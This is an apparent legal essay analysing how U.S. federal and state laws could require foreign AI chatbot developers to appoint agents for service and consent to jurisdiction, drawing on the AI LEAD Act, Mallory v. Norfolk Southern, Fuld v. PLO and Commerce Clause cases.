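Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 4(k)(1), serving a defendant normally gives a federal court jurisdiction only if the courts of the state where it sits would also have jurisdiction. Paragraph (C) makes an exception where a federal statute authorizes the service. Congress can therefore extend the jurisdiction of every federal court, within constitutional limits, by specifying in a statute where claimants may serve defendants. The federal securities laws do this by allowing service wherever the defendant may be found.

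The resident could argue that Title IV falls within the exception. The AI LEAD Act would create a claim in federal court and require the developer to appoint an agent to receive court papers, so serving that agent looks like service the statute authorizes. Company L would reply that Title IV requires developers to appoint an agent but doesn't specify the legal effect of serving one.

Company L's reply is probably stronger. In *Omni Capital v. Rudolf Wolff* (1987), a commodities statute let investors sue but did not provide for nationwide service on defendants. The Supreme Court refused to read such a provision into the statute, so a federal court in Louisiana had no jurisdiction over a British firm. The rulemakers later responded with Rule 4(k)(2), but if the resident relied on it, they would still have to argue over whether some state's courts could hear the claim.

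Congress can avoid the argument with one sentence: "A claimant may serve process in a liability action on the designated agent, and that service establishes personal jurisdiction in any district court of the United States." To spare developers from defending cases in distant courts, Congress could replace "any district court of the United States" with "the district court for the district where the injury occurred."

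### Older American agent laws

For decades, Congress has required foreign companies to name agents to accept legal papers. The closest model for Title IV is the vehicle law in Title 49 of the U.S. Code. A manufacturer that offers a vehicle or vehicle equipment for import must file the name of an agent for administrative and judicial proceedings. If it names no agent, a claimant can serve it by posting the papers in the office of the Secretary of Transportation.

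Like Title IV, the vehicle law has no consent clause, and there is no leading appeals court decision on whether naming an agent amounts to consent. The law's history suggests that it does not. NHTSA explained in answer to a 1978 letter that the purpose was to let the Department of Transportation serve manufacturers outside the country, and that a manufacturer in the United States did not need an agent. The notes to the statute show that the 1966 version allowed posting only for proceedings before the Secretary and court cases to enforce the safety rules. Congress dropped those words in rewording the law in 1994, and the notes treat them as surplus. A manufacturer sued by a crash victim could argue that Congress never meant posting to be used for private lawsuits.

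Posting is a poor method to copy for AI. A notice on a wall in Washington is unlikely to reach a developer abroad, so the developer could challenge a judgment that rests on it under the constitutional requirement of notice. Posting also resembles an old European practice that the Convention's negotiators wanted to eliminate, in which a claimant served a foreigner by leaving the papers with a local official. A better fallback would be to deliver the papers to the government office and send a copy to every email and postal address the developer has published.

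The vehicle rules have also needed more administration than one would expect for such a simple form. NHTSA rewrote them in 2005 partly to reduce repeated filings by manufacturers correcting common errors. If an official of the manufacturer signs as its agent, NHTSA requires a letter showing that the official had authority to appoint an agent and lives permanently in the United States or is an official of a domestic company, and it rejects filings without the letter. Manufacturers can now file online, according to NHTSA's *Designation of Agents*. The Attorney General would need similar power to reject defective filings, and staff to check them.

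In 2012 Congress added provisions that go beyond naming an agent. The Secretary may require manufacturers to identify their products and the retailers or distributors they supply. The Secretary may also make permission to import depend on obeying recall orders and allowing inspections, but must first let the manufacturer present information and must provide a way to apply for reinstatement. These provisions exempt established carmakers that had already certified their vehicles and named an agent. For AI, the product list would fill the gap in Title IV's registry, and the import rules are an example of a condition that continues to apply after the first filing. Import rules are easier to enforce for vehicles, though, because customs officers can hold a shipment of mopeds at a port but have no similar way to stop a chatbot's replies.

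Congress was more specific about where trucking companies must have an agent. The U.S. Code's *Service of process in court proceedings* requires a carrier to name an agent in each state in which it operates, and covers foreign carriers that only cross the United States between two places abroad. The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit held in *Ocepek v. Corporate Transport* (1991) that a carrier had consented to jurisdiction by naming an agent in the state under an earlier version of this law. Other federal courts have read the same requirement as dealing only with the delivery of court papers. More than thirty years after *Ocepek*, a claimant relying on a law that requires an agent but does not mention consent still cannot be sure whether naming an agent counts as consent.

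Under section 293 of the patent statute, by contrast, a patent owner who lives abroad may file the name of an American agent but does not have to. If the owner names nobody, or the agent cannot be found, the federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia can hear disputes about the patent as if the owner were there in person. Claimants therefore know which court can hear this limited set of claims, and they do not have to wait for the government to act. An AI law could likewise name one court for claims against developers that fail to register, but its judgments might be harder to enforce. A court can declare a patent invalid without help from abroad because the patent exists under American law, while a judgment against an unregistered chatbot company may have nothing in the country to act on.

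The Foreign Manufacturers Legal Accountability bills, introduced repeatedly in Congress from 2009, are the clearest precedent for adding consent to jurisdiction. They covered imported goods such as drugs, cosmetics and consumer products. A manufacturer above a minimum size would have had to name an agent in a state with a substantial connection to the import, distribution or sale of its products. By doing so, it would have consented to the jurisdiction of that state's courts. At least one version excluded claims by foreign plaintiffs over injuries outside the United States, which would have avoided many of the drawbacks of general jurisdiction.

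Under that design, if a manufacturer put its agent in California, someone injured in Maine could rely on the consent only by suing in California. To sue in Maine, the claimant would have to establish jurisdiction under the ordinary rules. A federal AI law could avoid this by requiring developers to consent to suit where the injury occurs instead of where their agent is located.

### The text in later bills

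In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn released a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages, with the acronym TRUMP AMERICA AI, that combines many senators' proposals on AI and the internet. Sections 741 to 743 repeat Title IV's agent requirement, bar on deployment and registry, changing only the cross-references. The draft therefore also lacks a consent clause, leaves "permanent resident" unclear and does not define "foreign developer."

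Title I of the same draft does contain the kind of service provision that Title IV lacks. It would impose a duty of care on chatbot developers, and a state attorney general suing in federal court to enforce that duty could serve the defendant wherever it "may be found." The part that lets injured individuals sue has no such provision. A court comparing the two might well conclude that Congress deliberately chose not to extend jurisdiction for suits by individuals.

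The draft also omits the AI LEAD Act's sentence that would expressly let states adopt stronger protections. Bexis (2025), writing on a blog about drug and device litigation, describes the act as a floor on which states can build. A state could rely on that sentence to add a consent requirement to the federal duty to name an agent. Blackburn's liability title keeps only the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. A state consent requirement would not obviously conflict with the federal duty, but developers could more easily argue that it did.

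Neither proposal has got far. The Senate referred the AI LEAD Act to its Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced, and BillTrack50 lists no later action, though Senators Welch and King joined as cosponsors in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk. Senator Marsha Blackburn's text was not a bill when it came out, and her office was still calling it a discussion draft in April. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* also described it as not formally introduced. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) noted that several committees might claim jurisdiction over it.

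The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and bills it has not passed expire then. Senator Durbin did not run for re-election, so the AI LEAD Act will need a new lead sponsor and a new number. Title IV is short enough to attach to another liability bill, such as Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Reintroduction would be a convenient time to add the product names, the start date and the sentence on service.

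### New York's RAISE Act

States can act without waiting for Congress, and New York already has. Its RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, to file a statement with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services before operating such a model in New York. In the statement, developers apparently must give their identity, addresses, owners and contact people, but need not name an agent for service or consent to suit.

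The state attorney general enforces the act, and injured people have no right to sue under it, so its drafters had little reason to think about private lawsuits. Company L would probably not have to file, because the act's duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

New York could still build on its filing requirement. It already has an office to receive the statements and a rule against operating without filing one, so the legislature would only need to require that each statement also name an agent and include a signed consent to be sued over injuries in the state. To reach companion chatbots like Company L's, it would also have to extend the duty to smaller developers, perhaps by basing coverage on the number of New York users instead of worldwide revenue.

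## Testing the condition against due process in the United States

A developer that has registered and signed the required terms can still argue that the Constitution did not allow the legislature to impose them. The usual argument is based on due process, the guarantee that government will not take a person's or company's property without fair legal procedure. The Fourteenth Amendment applies this guarantee to the states, so it would govern a New York law that made Company L accept lawsuits in New York. The Fifth Amendment applies it to the federal government, so it would govern the AI LEAD Act. Federal courts mostly applied the same limits on jurisdiction under both amendments until June 2025, when the Supreme Court allowed Congress to extend jurisdiction further than the states can. A condition that is doubtful in a state law may therefore be constitutional in a federal one.

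### From Pennsylvania Fire to Daimler

Consent by registration rests on *Pennsylvania Fire v. Gold Issue Mining* (1917). Justice Neil Gorsuch recounted its facts in the leading modern Supreme Court case, *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern Railway Co* (2023). A Pennsylvania insurer refused to pay an Arizona mining company after the company's insured smelter in Colorado burned down. The mining company sued in Missouri, which had no connection with the dispute. Missouri required out-of-state insurers to appoint a state official as their agent for service and to accept service on that official as valid in any suit, and this insurer had complied for more than a decade. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the insurer could not object to a suit it had agreed to accept as a condition of doing business in Missouri. The Court acknowledged that the result might have been different if the insurer had never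 appointed an agent.

In *International Shoe v. Washington* (1945), the Supreme Court allowed Washington State to sue a company that had not registered there because of the business the company did in the state. Later decisions developed that reasoning into the modern rules on specific and general jurisdiction. *Daimler v. Bauman* (2014) confined general jurisdiction, except in unusual cases, to a company's home states. In 2017 the Court applied that rule to BNSF, a railroad with tracks and employees in Montana, and held that Montana's courts could not hear claims unrelated to what the railroad did there.

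The two lines of cases were hard to reconcile. A railroad did not become open to every possible claim in a state just by running trains through it every day, but under the 1917 decision it might if it had filed a form with the state.

### Mallory v. Norfolk Southern

Robert Mallory worked for the railroad Norfolk Southern as a freight-car mechanic for nearly 20 years, first in Ohio and then in Virginia. He later developed cancer, which he blamed on asbestos and chemicals at work, and sued the railroad in Pennsylvania. He had lived in Pennsylvania for a while after leaving the job but had moved back to Virginia before he sued. The railroad was incorporated and headquartered in Virginia.

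Mallory relied on the railroad's 1998 registration in Pennsylvania. State law requires out-of-state companies to register before doing business there, and provides that registration lets the state's courts "exercise general personal jurisdiction" over them. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court agreed that these provisions covered Mallory's claim but held that they violated due process. The U.S. Supreme Court set that decision aside by five votes to four.

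Justices Gorsuch, Thomas, Alito, Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that the railroad had consented to suit by registering, and that *Pennsylvania Fire* was still good law and controlled the case. In their view, the limits that began with *International Shoe* protect companies that have not consented. They also saw nothing unfair in making this railroad defend itself in Pennsylvania.

Only four of the five justices supported Gorsuch's broader reasoning. He pointed out that a person who steps off a plane in California can receive court papers there and have to answer any kind of claim, and he saw no reason to treat a company that had agreed to be found in a state more leniently. He answered the complaint that registration is only paperwork by noting that a company faces every claim in the state where it incorporated because it filed a certificate there, even if it operates entirely elsewhere.

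Justice Alito supplied the fifth vote but did not join that reasoning. He described the question as whether a state may impose the condition on a "large out-of-state corporation with substantial operations in a State," and stressed how closely the facts matched those of *Pennsylvania Fire*. He also doubted that the Pennsylvania law satisfied the dormant Commerce Clause. The Court declined to hear that separate argument in October 2026, according to WLF's *Norfolk Southern v. Mallory* (2026). Because the majority depended on Alito's vote, a state that relies on *Mallory* has to consider whether its own case resembles the railroad's.

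### Whether an AI developer looks like the railroad

The opinions in *Mallory* put weight on these facts:

- The statute openly linked registration to general jurisdiction.
- The railroad did register. It named a local office and kept its filings up to date for more than 20 years.
- The railroad admitted that it had understood the consequences when it registered.
- It had nearly 5,000 employees and more than 2,400 miles of track in Pennsylvania, and by 2020 it employed more people there than in Virginia.

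A well-drafted registration condition would give a state the first three facts against Company L, because the statute would state what the developer accepts and the developer would sign it. Notice is still disputed for general company registration. Samsung has asked the Supreme Court whether a state may claim general jurisdiction over a company that registered before the state's courts announced that registration had this effect, according to Atlantic Legal Foundation's *Consent-By-Registration Needs Due Process Guardrails*. The Court asked the other side for a response in August 2026, according to the docket in the Supreme Court's *Samsung Electronics America, Inc. v. Jordan Brewer* (2026). A new AI law would avoid this problem because its terms would exist before anyone registered under it.

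The fourth fact is harder to match because Company L has users and revenue in the state but no employees, buildings or equipment there. According to JD Supra, after the Supreme Court refused in October 2025 to hear a challenge by the agricultural company Syngenta, registered companies remained open to general jurisdiction in Pennsylvania regardless of the extent of their operations there. The 1917 decision supports that reading, since the Court based it on what the insurer had agreed to, not on how much business the insurer did.

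The point may not be settled. Alito found the suit fair partly because the railroad had extensive operations in Pennsylvania and had used the state's courts many times. Company L has probably never sued anyone there. A justice who shared Alito's view could therefore accept the railroad's consent and still reject Company L's.

Justice Jackson thought the railroad had a real choice because Pennsylvania required companies to register only if they did regular, systematic or extensive local business, not merely for sending trains through. An AI law that applied from a developer's first local user would leave less of a choice, since a small developer might cross the line without noticing. A threshold of, say, 10,000 local users would make the law more like Pennsylvania's.

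### Barrett's dissent

Justice Barrett, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Kagan and Kavanaugh, argued that Pennsylvania had evaded a constitutional limit by calling registration consent. A state may not subject a company to every claim merely because it does business there. But every state requires companies to register before doing business, so if a state can treat registration as consent, it can gain the forbidden power by passing a statute.

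Barrett tested this with a hypothetical law that subjects any corporation doing business in the state to general jurisdiction. That law would be invalid under the Montana railroad decision, yet it gives companies just as clear a warning as Pennsylvania's. Barrett reasoned that if doing business after such a warning amounts to consent, the invalid law becomes valid. Gorsuch answered that courts have long treated many kinds of conduct as submission to a court, including signing a contract or missing a procedural step. That is true, but it does not fully answer Barrett's argument, because a state does not normally make access to its whole market depend on those acts.

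The dissent objected in part that Pennsylvania's statute lists consent separately from registration and that the forms the railroad filed never mentioned jurisdiction. The insurer in the 1917 case, by contrast, had signed a power of attorney accepting service. The majority replied that consent needs no "magic words." A registration condition can avoid this dispute by requiring the developer to sign an express consent to jurisdiction.

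Express signed consent would not resolve Barrett's main objection, that Pennsylvania had no connection with Mallory's claim. But Barrett accepted that states may attach reasonable conditions to market access, and cited older decisions that allowed states to require consent to suits over a company's local business. The dissenters and the majority seem to agree on that narrower kind of consent.

### Whether consent is voluntary when it is the price of entry

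Company L could argue that it never really agreed, because the law required it to complete a form to keep selling its chatbot in the state. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court took much the same view of the railroad's position, describing it as compelled submission.

Jackson answered in *Mallory* that the law often enforces choices people make under pressure. A criminal defendant who accepts a plea bargain gives up the right to a trial, and courts enforce the bargain. Norfolk Southern had far less at stake, and it could have decided that the Pennsylvania market was not worth the risk of being sued there.

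The comparison has limits because the Supreme Court has sometimes barred states from requiring companies to give up rights in this way. In *Home Insurance v. Morse* (1874) and *Barron v. Burnside* (1887), it held that a state could not make out-of-state companies give up in advance their right to move lawsuits to federal court as a condition of doing business there, although a company could waive that right in a particular case. Barrett thought the same rule should apply to personal jurisdiction because the limits on it protect other states as well as defendants. Gorsuch replied that neither case was about personal jurisdiction or due process.

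It is more useful to ask what the state could have done without the consent than whether the consent was "real", which probably won't resolve this. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fuld Preview* notes that courts discuss consent as though it had one fixed meaning, although its uses have changed considerably over the years. A state court could probably hear the claims of Company L's local users without the company's consent, so the pressure to sign takes little away from the company. Without that consent, the state could not hear a claim by a user on another continent who was hurt there. Its power over that claim would come entirely from the signature, so it matters a good deal how the state obtained it.

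The due process objection is weak against requiring consent to local claims but serious against requiring consent to general jurisdiction. The Supreme Court rejected the objection to general jurisdiction in *Mallory*, where the defendant was a railroad with thousands of local workers. A developer with no local presence would have a better case for asking the Court to reconsider.

### Congress and Fuld v. PLO

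Congress's position is different because of the Supreme Court's decision in *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025). The Antiterrorism Act of 1990 lets Americans injured by international terrorism sue for three times their losses. American victims of attacks in Israel, and the families of other victims, sued the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) and the Palestinian Authority, which governs parts of the West Bank and Gaza. In 2015 a jury awarded them $218.5 million, which the act tripled to $655.5 million. In 2016 an appeals court threw out the judgment for lack of jurisdiction because the attacks were not connected with the United States or aimed at it.

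Congress responded with new legislation, most recently in 2019. The 2019 statute names both organizations and provides that they "shall be deemed to have consented" to jurisdiction in Antiterrorism Act cases if they make certain payments or carry on certain activities in the United States after a set date. The payments are those to people imprisoned for attacks that injured or killed Americans, or to the families of attackers who died in such attacks. The activities are keeping an office in the United States or doing anything while physically there, apart from their work at the United Nations.

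The lower courts held the statute unconstitutional, and the Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for seven justices, explained that the limits on state courts ensure that defendants are treated fairly and stop states from intruding on one another. The second purpose does not apply to the federal government, whose authority covers the whole country and extends abroad. The Court therefore refused to extend the Fourteenth Amendment's requirement of minimum contacts, meaning a sufficient connection between the defendant and the state where the case is heard, to the Fifth Amendment. At least seven federal appeals courts had taken the opposite position, according to Jenner & Block's *US Supreme Court Opens the Door to More Flexible Personal Jurisdiction Test*.

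Roberts did not say how far Congress can go. He upheld this statute because it was narrow:

- It covered only claims under the Antiterrorism Act, which belong to Americans injured by terrorism.
- It applied only if the defendants did specific things that Congress had long tried to deter or restrict.
- It named two organizations with which the United States had dealt for decades, so they had full notice.
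- It reflected a judgment by Congress and the President about foreign policy, to which courts usually defer.

An AI registration law would share some of these features, since it could cover only injuries from AI systems and registration would give notice. But it would apply to many ordinary companies, and Roberts emphasized that the 2019 statute did not reach "any run-of-the-mill private defendant," a description that fits Company L. Company L's connection with the United States is closer than the PLO's, however, because the lawsuit is about a product it sells to Americans, while the PLO's payments took place overseas. For claims by its American users, Company L would probably satisfy even the older test, so long as a court could count its contacts with the whole country.

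The Court also considered whether jurisdiction was reasonable, without deciding whether the Fifth Amendment requires it to be. It used factors familiar from state cases, including the burden on the defendants and the interests of the United States and the claimants. The burden was manageable for organizations with billion-dollar budgets that had litigated these cases in America for decades, and it would be manageable for Company L. Title IV of the AI LEAD Act would also cover the student with the film-recommendation program, who would have a much stronger objection.

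Although the 2019 statute used the language of consent, the Court expressly declined to decide whether it met the requirements for consent in cases such as *Mallory*, because the conduct that triggered the statute already had a meaningful relationship to the United States. It is therefore unsettled whether Congress can use registration to obtain power over claims that have no such relationship. A federal law would be more secure if it tied jurisdiction to the developer's conduct, such as offering the system to people in the United States, and treated the signed consent as additional support.

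Justice Thomas would have gone much further. In a part of his opinion that Gorsuch joined, he concluded that the Fifth Amendment sets no territorial limit on federal courts' jurisdiction. Early American judges took their limits on jurisdiction from international law and accepted that Congress could override them with a clear command. Justice Story, for example, wrote in 1828 that a court would have to follow a statute summoning someone from the other side of the world. Under Thomas's approach, judges could not strike down a law because a foreign government would likely retaliate, and would have to leave that risk to Congress and the President. Only two justices have adopted this view, and the government asked the Court not to decide the question.

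### How lower courts have used Fuld

The first appeals decisions suggest that judges will still limit jurisdiction over foreign defendants, despite Congress's wider power. In *Rodriguez v. Imperial Brands*, decided on July 23, 2026, the former owners of a Cuban tobacco company sued two British companies under a federal statute on property that Cuba had confiscated. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Eleventh Circuit Applies Fuld in Helms-Burton Case* explains that the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, no longer required minimum contacts under Rule 4(k)(2), the rule for foreign defendants that no state's courts can reach. The court still dismissed the British companies because it thought jurisdiction would be unreasonable, partly because of the burden on them, which included a British law that forbade them to comply with the American statute.

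The blog agreed with the result but argued that the court had misread *Fuld*. It argued that the minimum-contacts test should remain the default until Congress specifically addresses jurisdiction in a statute, as it did for the PLO. If other courts adopt that reading, the AI LEAD Act would gain little from *Fuld*, because Title IV does not mention jurisdiction.

Three weeks later, the Ninth Circuit upheld jurisdiction under a statute in which Congress gave federal courts jurisdiction over foreign states in listed situations. Devas, an Indian company, wanted to enforce a $562.5 million arbitration award against Antrix, a company that India's government owns. The court assumed that jurisdiction had to be reasonable and found that it was, as the opinion in FindLaw's *Devas Multimedia Private Limited v. Antrix Corp. Ltd* shows. Daily Journal's *9th Circuit issues first of its kind ruling in international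 arbitration dispute* summarizes the factors: the United States had treaty obligations to enforce such awards, Antrix was a sophisticated company with substantial resources, and only an American court could reach its property in the United States.

The District of Columbia's federal appeals court has been more hesitant. In *Gligorov v. Brunei* (2026), it dismissed a foreign investigator's claims against three foreign companies over events that took place almost entirely abroad. Transnational Litigation Blog's *D.C. Circuit on Personal Jurisdiction in Foreign-Cubed Cases* explains that the court did not have to decide whether the Fifth Amendment requires reasonableness, because the investigator had conceded that it does. The court also wondered whether *Fuld* fits cases where jurisdiction comes from a court rule instead of a statute.

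The same appeals court held in July 2026 that *Fuld* does not loosen the limits on the District's own local courts, although the Fifth Amendment governs them. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *D.C. Circuit Holds Fuld Does Not Apply to District of Columbia*, the court reasoned that *Fuld* rested on the reach of the national government, which a local court lacks. State courts are in a similar position, so if the resident sued Company L in one, even under a federal AI law, the judge would presumably still apply the Fourteenth Amendment. Congress can give claimants the benefit of *Fuld* most reliably by letting them sue in federal court.

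### Agent for service

A state or Congress can safely require a developer to name an agent for service of process, because serving an agent the developer chose easily meets the notice requirement that the Supreme Court stressed in *Schlunk*.

A state risks requiring more than it intended. In *Pennsylvania Fire*, the insurer's appointment of an agent for any suit itself counted as consent to general jurisdiction. A state that wants only an agent should therefore specify that naming one does not affect the developer's right to contest jurisdiction.

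### Consent to local claims

A state law imposing this condition would very likely satisfy due process. In *Mallory*, all nine justices either upheld a broader condition or accepted that a state may ask a company to consent to suits connected with its local business. It is harder to decide which claims count as local. Gorsuch's survey of nineteenth-century statutes in *Mallory* offers two models. Iowa and Texas required consent to claims that arose in the state, whoever brought them, while New York and Wisconsin required consent to claims by their own residents.

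For AI, the Iowa model is the safer starting point. It would cover a visitor whom Company L's chatbot harms in the state, and the state clearly has an interest in what happens within its borders. The New York model would also cover a resident who used the chatbot and was harmed while living abroad. A state has an interest in giving its residents a convenient court, but the claim may have no connection with the state, which troubled the dissenters. A legislature that wants both models should put them in separate clauses, so that a court can strike down one and keep the other.

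Under a federal law, the developer's contacts with the whole country would count, which is an advantage. Section 401 of the AI LEAD Act could support jurisdiction if Congress added a sentence saying that service on the developer's agent establishes it, limited to harm from a system the developer offered in the United States. That limit would supply the connection the Court relied on in *Fuld*. Limiting jurisdiction to the district where the injury occurred would also make the burden on a small developer easier to defend.

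### Consent to general jurisdiction

*Mallory* supports a state that requires foreign developers to consent to general jurisdiction when they register, if the statute is explicit and the developer actually registers. The outcome is uncertain for a developer with users but no operations in the state, and a ruling against the requirement could take years. I think the claimant bears the practical risk, because an appeals court could reverse a judgment won under a general-jurisdiction clause, even though the trial court could have heard a local claim on ordinary grounds. The statute should therefore make consent to local claims a separate promise that survives if a court rejects the rest.

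Congress has even less precedent to cite for a general-jurisdiction clause. Roberts noted in *Fuld* that the 2019 statute did not expose the PLO to all sorts of civil claims, whereas a general-jurisdiction clause would expose Company L to them. Thomas's reasoning would support the clause, but only Gorsuch joined it. Even if courts upheld the clause, it might not achieve much, because they presume that a federal statute covers only conduct in the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. A user hurt by Company L in a third country might be able to sue in an American court but have no claim under American law.

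### Local companies, deposits and insurance

Requiring a developer to form a local company avoids the argument over consent, because a company always faces general jurisdiction where it incorporated. But that jurisdiction covers only the local company, so a resident suing the parent would still need the parent's own consent or contacts with the state. The legislature can make the local company liable for the parent's systems and limit that liability to injuries to local users.

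A deposit does not give a court power over the developer either. Claimants could once sue an absent defendant over an unrelated matter by seizing its property in the state, but the Supreme Court rejected that practice in *Shaffer v. Heitner* (1977). If Company L's only link with a state were $12 million in a local bank, a user from another continent could not rely on the money to bring a claim there. The law should require Company L to consent to local claims as well as make the deposit, and should let it dispute a claim before the state pays it from the fund.

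## Testing a state's condition against the Commerce Clause

Justice Alito cast the deciding vote against Norfolk Southern's due process argument in *Mallory*, but he thought the railroad might still win under the Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade among the states and with other countries. The Supreme Court has long held that this clause also limits the states, even where Congress has passed no law. Under this limit, known as the dormant Commerce Clause, a state generally may not favour local businesses over outside ones, or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefits justify. The limit does not bind Congress, so it applies to a New York or California registration law but not to Title IV of the AI LEAD Act.

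### Alito's argument

In his *Mallory* concurrence, Alito explained that due process could not help the railroad because the right belongs to the defendant, who can give it up by consenting. But a state that hears a dispute from elsewhere also intrudes on the states where the events happened, and Alito thought the Commerce Clause was the better way to protect their interests. He reasoned that outside companies have a right to do business in Pennsylvania only because of the dormant Commerce Clause, so the same doctrine may limit the conditions that Pennsylvania attaches to that right.

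He then considered whether the law discriminates. An outside company must accept every possible lawsuit in Pennsylvania to sell there, while a Pennsylvania company generally faces no similar demand when it expands into another state. A discriminatory law almost always fails. The state can save it only by proving that it serves a legitimate local purpose that no neutral law could serve as well.

Alito was more confident that the law imposes an undue burden. Under this second test, from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), courts uphold a neutral law unless its burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. A company that can be sued in Pennsylvania over any claim has to plan for Pennsylvania's damages rules and procedures wherever it operates. Large companies may adapt by rearranging their subsidiaries, but small ones may stay out of the state or do business there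 without registering, which leaves claimants with no agent to serve.

He relied on two older decisions to assess the size of the burden. In *Davis v. Farmers' Co-operative Equity* (1923), a Kansas company sued a Kansas railroad in Minnesota over a claim that had nothing to do with Minnesota. The railroad had no track there, only an agent who solicited freight business, and Minnesota required railroads with such agents to accept suits on any claim. The Supreme Court held that this requirement unreasonably burdened interstate commerce.

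*Bendix Autolite v. Midwesco* (1988) concerned an Ohio time limit on lawsuits that protected an out-of-state company only if it had appointed an agent in Ohio, which meant accepting general jurisdiction there. Midwesco, an Illinois company, had installed a boiler system in Ohio without appointing an agent, and its customer sued years later. The Court held that Ohio could not force companies to choose between answering any claim in its courts and remaining open to suit indefinitely.

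The dispute in *Bendix* was local, since the boiler and the customer were both in Ohio. Midwesco still won, because the condition Ohio attached to the time limit was too broad. If a state denied a time-limit defense to unregistered AI developers, and registering meant consenting to general jurisdiction, Company L could raise the same objection, even in a suit by a resident.

In the last step of his argument, Alito accepted that a state has an interest in harm within its borders, and that it may have an interest in giving its residents a convenient court. But he found no legitimate local interest in a suit by an outsider against an outside company over events outside the state, and without such an interest even a modest burden is excessive.

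### Replies to Alito

Robert Mallory died in July 2024, and his estate continued the case. The Estate of Robert Thurston Mallory's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) responds to the discrimination argument that Pennsylvania companies already face every claim in Pennsylvania, so the law puts registered out-of-state companies on an equal footing with them. Alito instead compared the burdens companies take on when they expand into another state. His comparison depends partly on other states not copying Pennsylvania. If they all did, a Pennsylvania company would face the same burden in every other state, and the objection would be to the burden on all national businesses, wherever they are based.

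The burden argument is harder to make after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, which the Supreme Court decided about six weeks before *Mallory*. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, wherever the farm was. Most of the cost fell on farmers in other states, but the Court rejected their challenge. The farmers had conceded that the law did not discriminate, and the Court refused to hold that a state law is invalid just because it affects what people do elsewhere. The decision makes judges less likely to strike down a neutral registration law because it is expensive to comply with.

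The pork decision does less to support consent to general jurisdiction. California's pork law benefited Californians by keeping meat they considered immoral out of their shops. A state has trouble naming a comparable benefit from hearing a nonresident's claim about events elsewhere. Norfolk Southern's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) also stresses that the pork decision recognized the Court's particular suspicion of state rules on trucks and trains. Company L could not make that argument, because a chatbot is not a means of transport and a developer can leave a state far more easily than a railroad can.

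The estate also relied on *Eli Lilly v. Sav-On-Drugs* (1961), in which the Court held that a drug company did not escape New Jersey's registration law merely because it also sold across state lines. That holding supports a duty to register but doesn't establish that a state may attach any condition it likes to registration. Norfolk Southern's *Petitioner's Reply Brief* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court abandoned the theory that a state may attach any condition to the privilege of doing business decades ago.

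Another case the estate relied on matters more for AI developers. In *Denver & Rio Grande Western v. Terte* (1932), a man injured in Colorado moved to Missouri and sued two railroads there. The Court let the case continue against the Santa Fe, which ran trains in Missouri and had registered there. It dismissed the case against the Rio Grande, which only kept offices in Missouri to solicit business. The estate compared Norfolk Southern to the Santa Fe. The railroad answered that Mallory, unlike the injured man in *Terte*, did not live in the state where he sued.

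Alito wrote only for himself, so his concurrence does not bind other courts. BNSF Railway's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) counts five justices on his side, because the four dissenters in *Mallory* also thought Pennsylvania had no legitimate interest in the dispute. But the dissenters made that point to explain why the law violated due process. They may well agree with Alito about the Commerce Clause too, though they have not yet had to vote on it.

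### Rulings and refusals since Mallory

Tanner Lynn, an Iowan who worked for BNSF, was operating a snowplow car in South Dakota in December 2022 when it derailed. He sued BNSF in Minnesota, where the railroad has 1,489 miles of track and about 1,800 employees. BNSF quoted Justice Alito in arguing that the suit violated the Commerce Clause. The Minnesota Court of Appeals rejected the argument in July 2025 in an opinion that BNSF Railway's *Appendix* reprints.

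The court reasoned mainly that the Minnesota Supreme Court had upheld similar suits against railroads in 1923 and 1927, and that a concurrence could not overrule those decisions. In the earlier cases, the Minnesota Supreme Court had distinguished *Davis* because the railroads did extensive business in Minnesota instead of merely soliciting it. The judges also thought that Congress had accepted the burden by allowing injured railroad workers to sue wherever the railroad does business. They noted that BNSF had not explained how its argument fitted the modern test. The opinion is nonprecedential, so it has little force even in Minnesota.

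A developer could distinguish most of this. Company L has no track or workers in Minnesota, and no federal statute lets chatbot users sue wherever a chatbot company does business. BNSF also disputes the reading of the railroad statute, because the Supreme Court held in 2017 that the statute does not give courts personal jurisdiction.

In Pennsylvania, the Superior Court, an intermediate appeals court, refused in March 2025 to hear an early appeal by Hunt Refining that raised the same question. According to Norfolk Southern, the judges explained that "concurring opinions have no legal effect" and later cited that explanation when they turned down the railroad's own appeal. The judges were right that Alito's opinion did not bind them, but their explanation does not address *Davis* and *Bendix*, which are decisions of the full Court.

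On September 29, 2025, a federal judge in Kansas also rejected the Commerce Clause argument in *American Food & Vending v. Goodyear Tire & Rubber*. Norfolk Southern says the ruling rests partly on *Mallory*, although *Mallory* left the question open. BNSF reports that the judge also followed a 2006 Kansas Supreme Court decision that treated registration as consent. An appeal to the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Kansas, was still pending in June 2026, according to the estate. It could produce the first federal appeals ruling on the question since *Mallory*.

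Companies have asked the Supreme Court three times to decide the Commerce Clause question, and it has refused each time. On October 6, 2025, it declined to hear a case about injuries from the weedkiller paraquat. Syngenta and the other chemical companies had called the case "the necessary sequel to Mallory" (Mealey's, *Supreme Court Refuses To Hear Companies' Challenge To Paraquat Injury Ruling*, 2025). The Court turned down BNSF on May 4, 2026 (WLF, *BNSF v. Lynn*, 2026), and Norfolk Southern on October 5, 2026.

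The Court's refusal to hear these three cases did not settle the Commerce Clause question. The Court hears a case only if four justices vote to take it, and it seldom explains a refusal. Each case also had features that might have discouraged the justices from taking it. BNSF said the state courts in the paraquat case gave no reasoned opinions, and the Minnesota opinion was nonprecedential.

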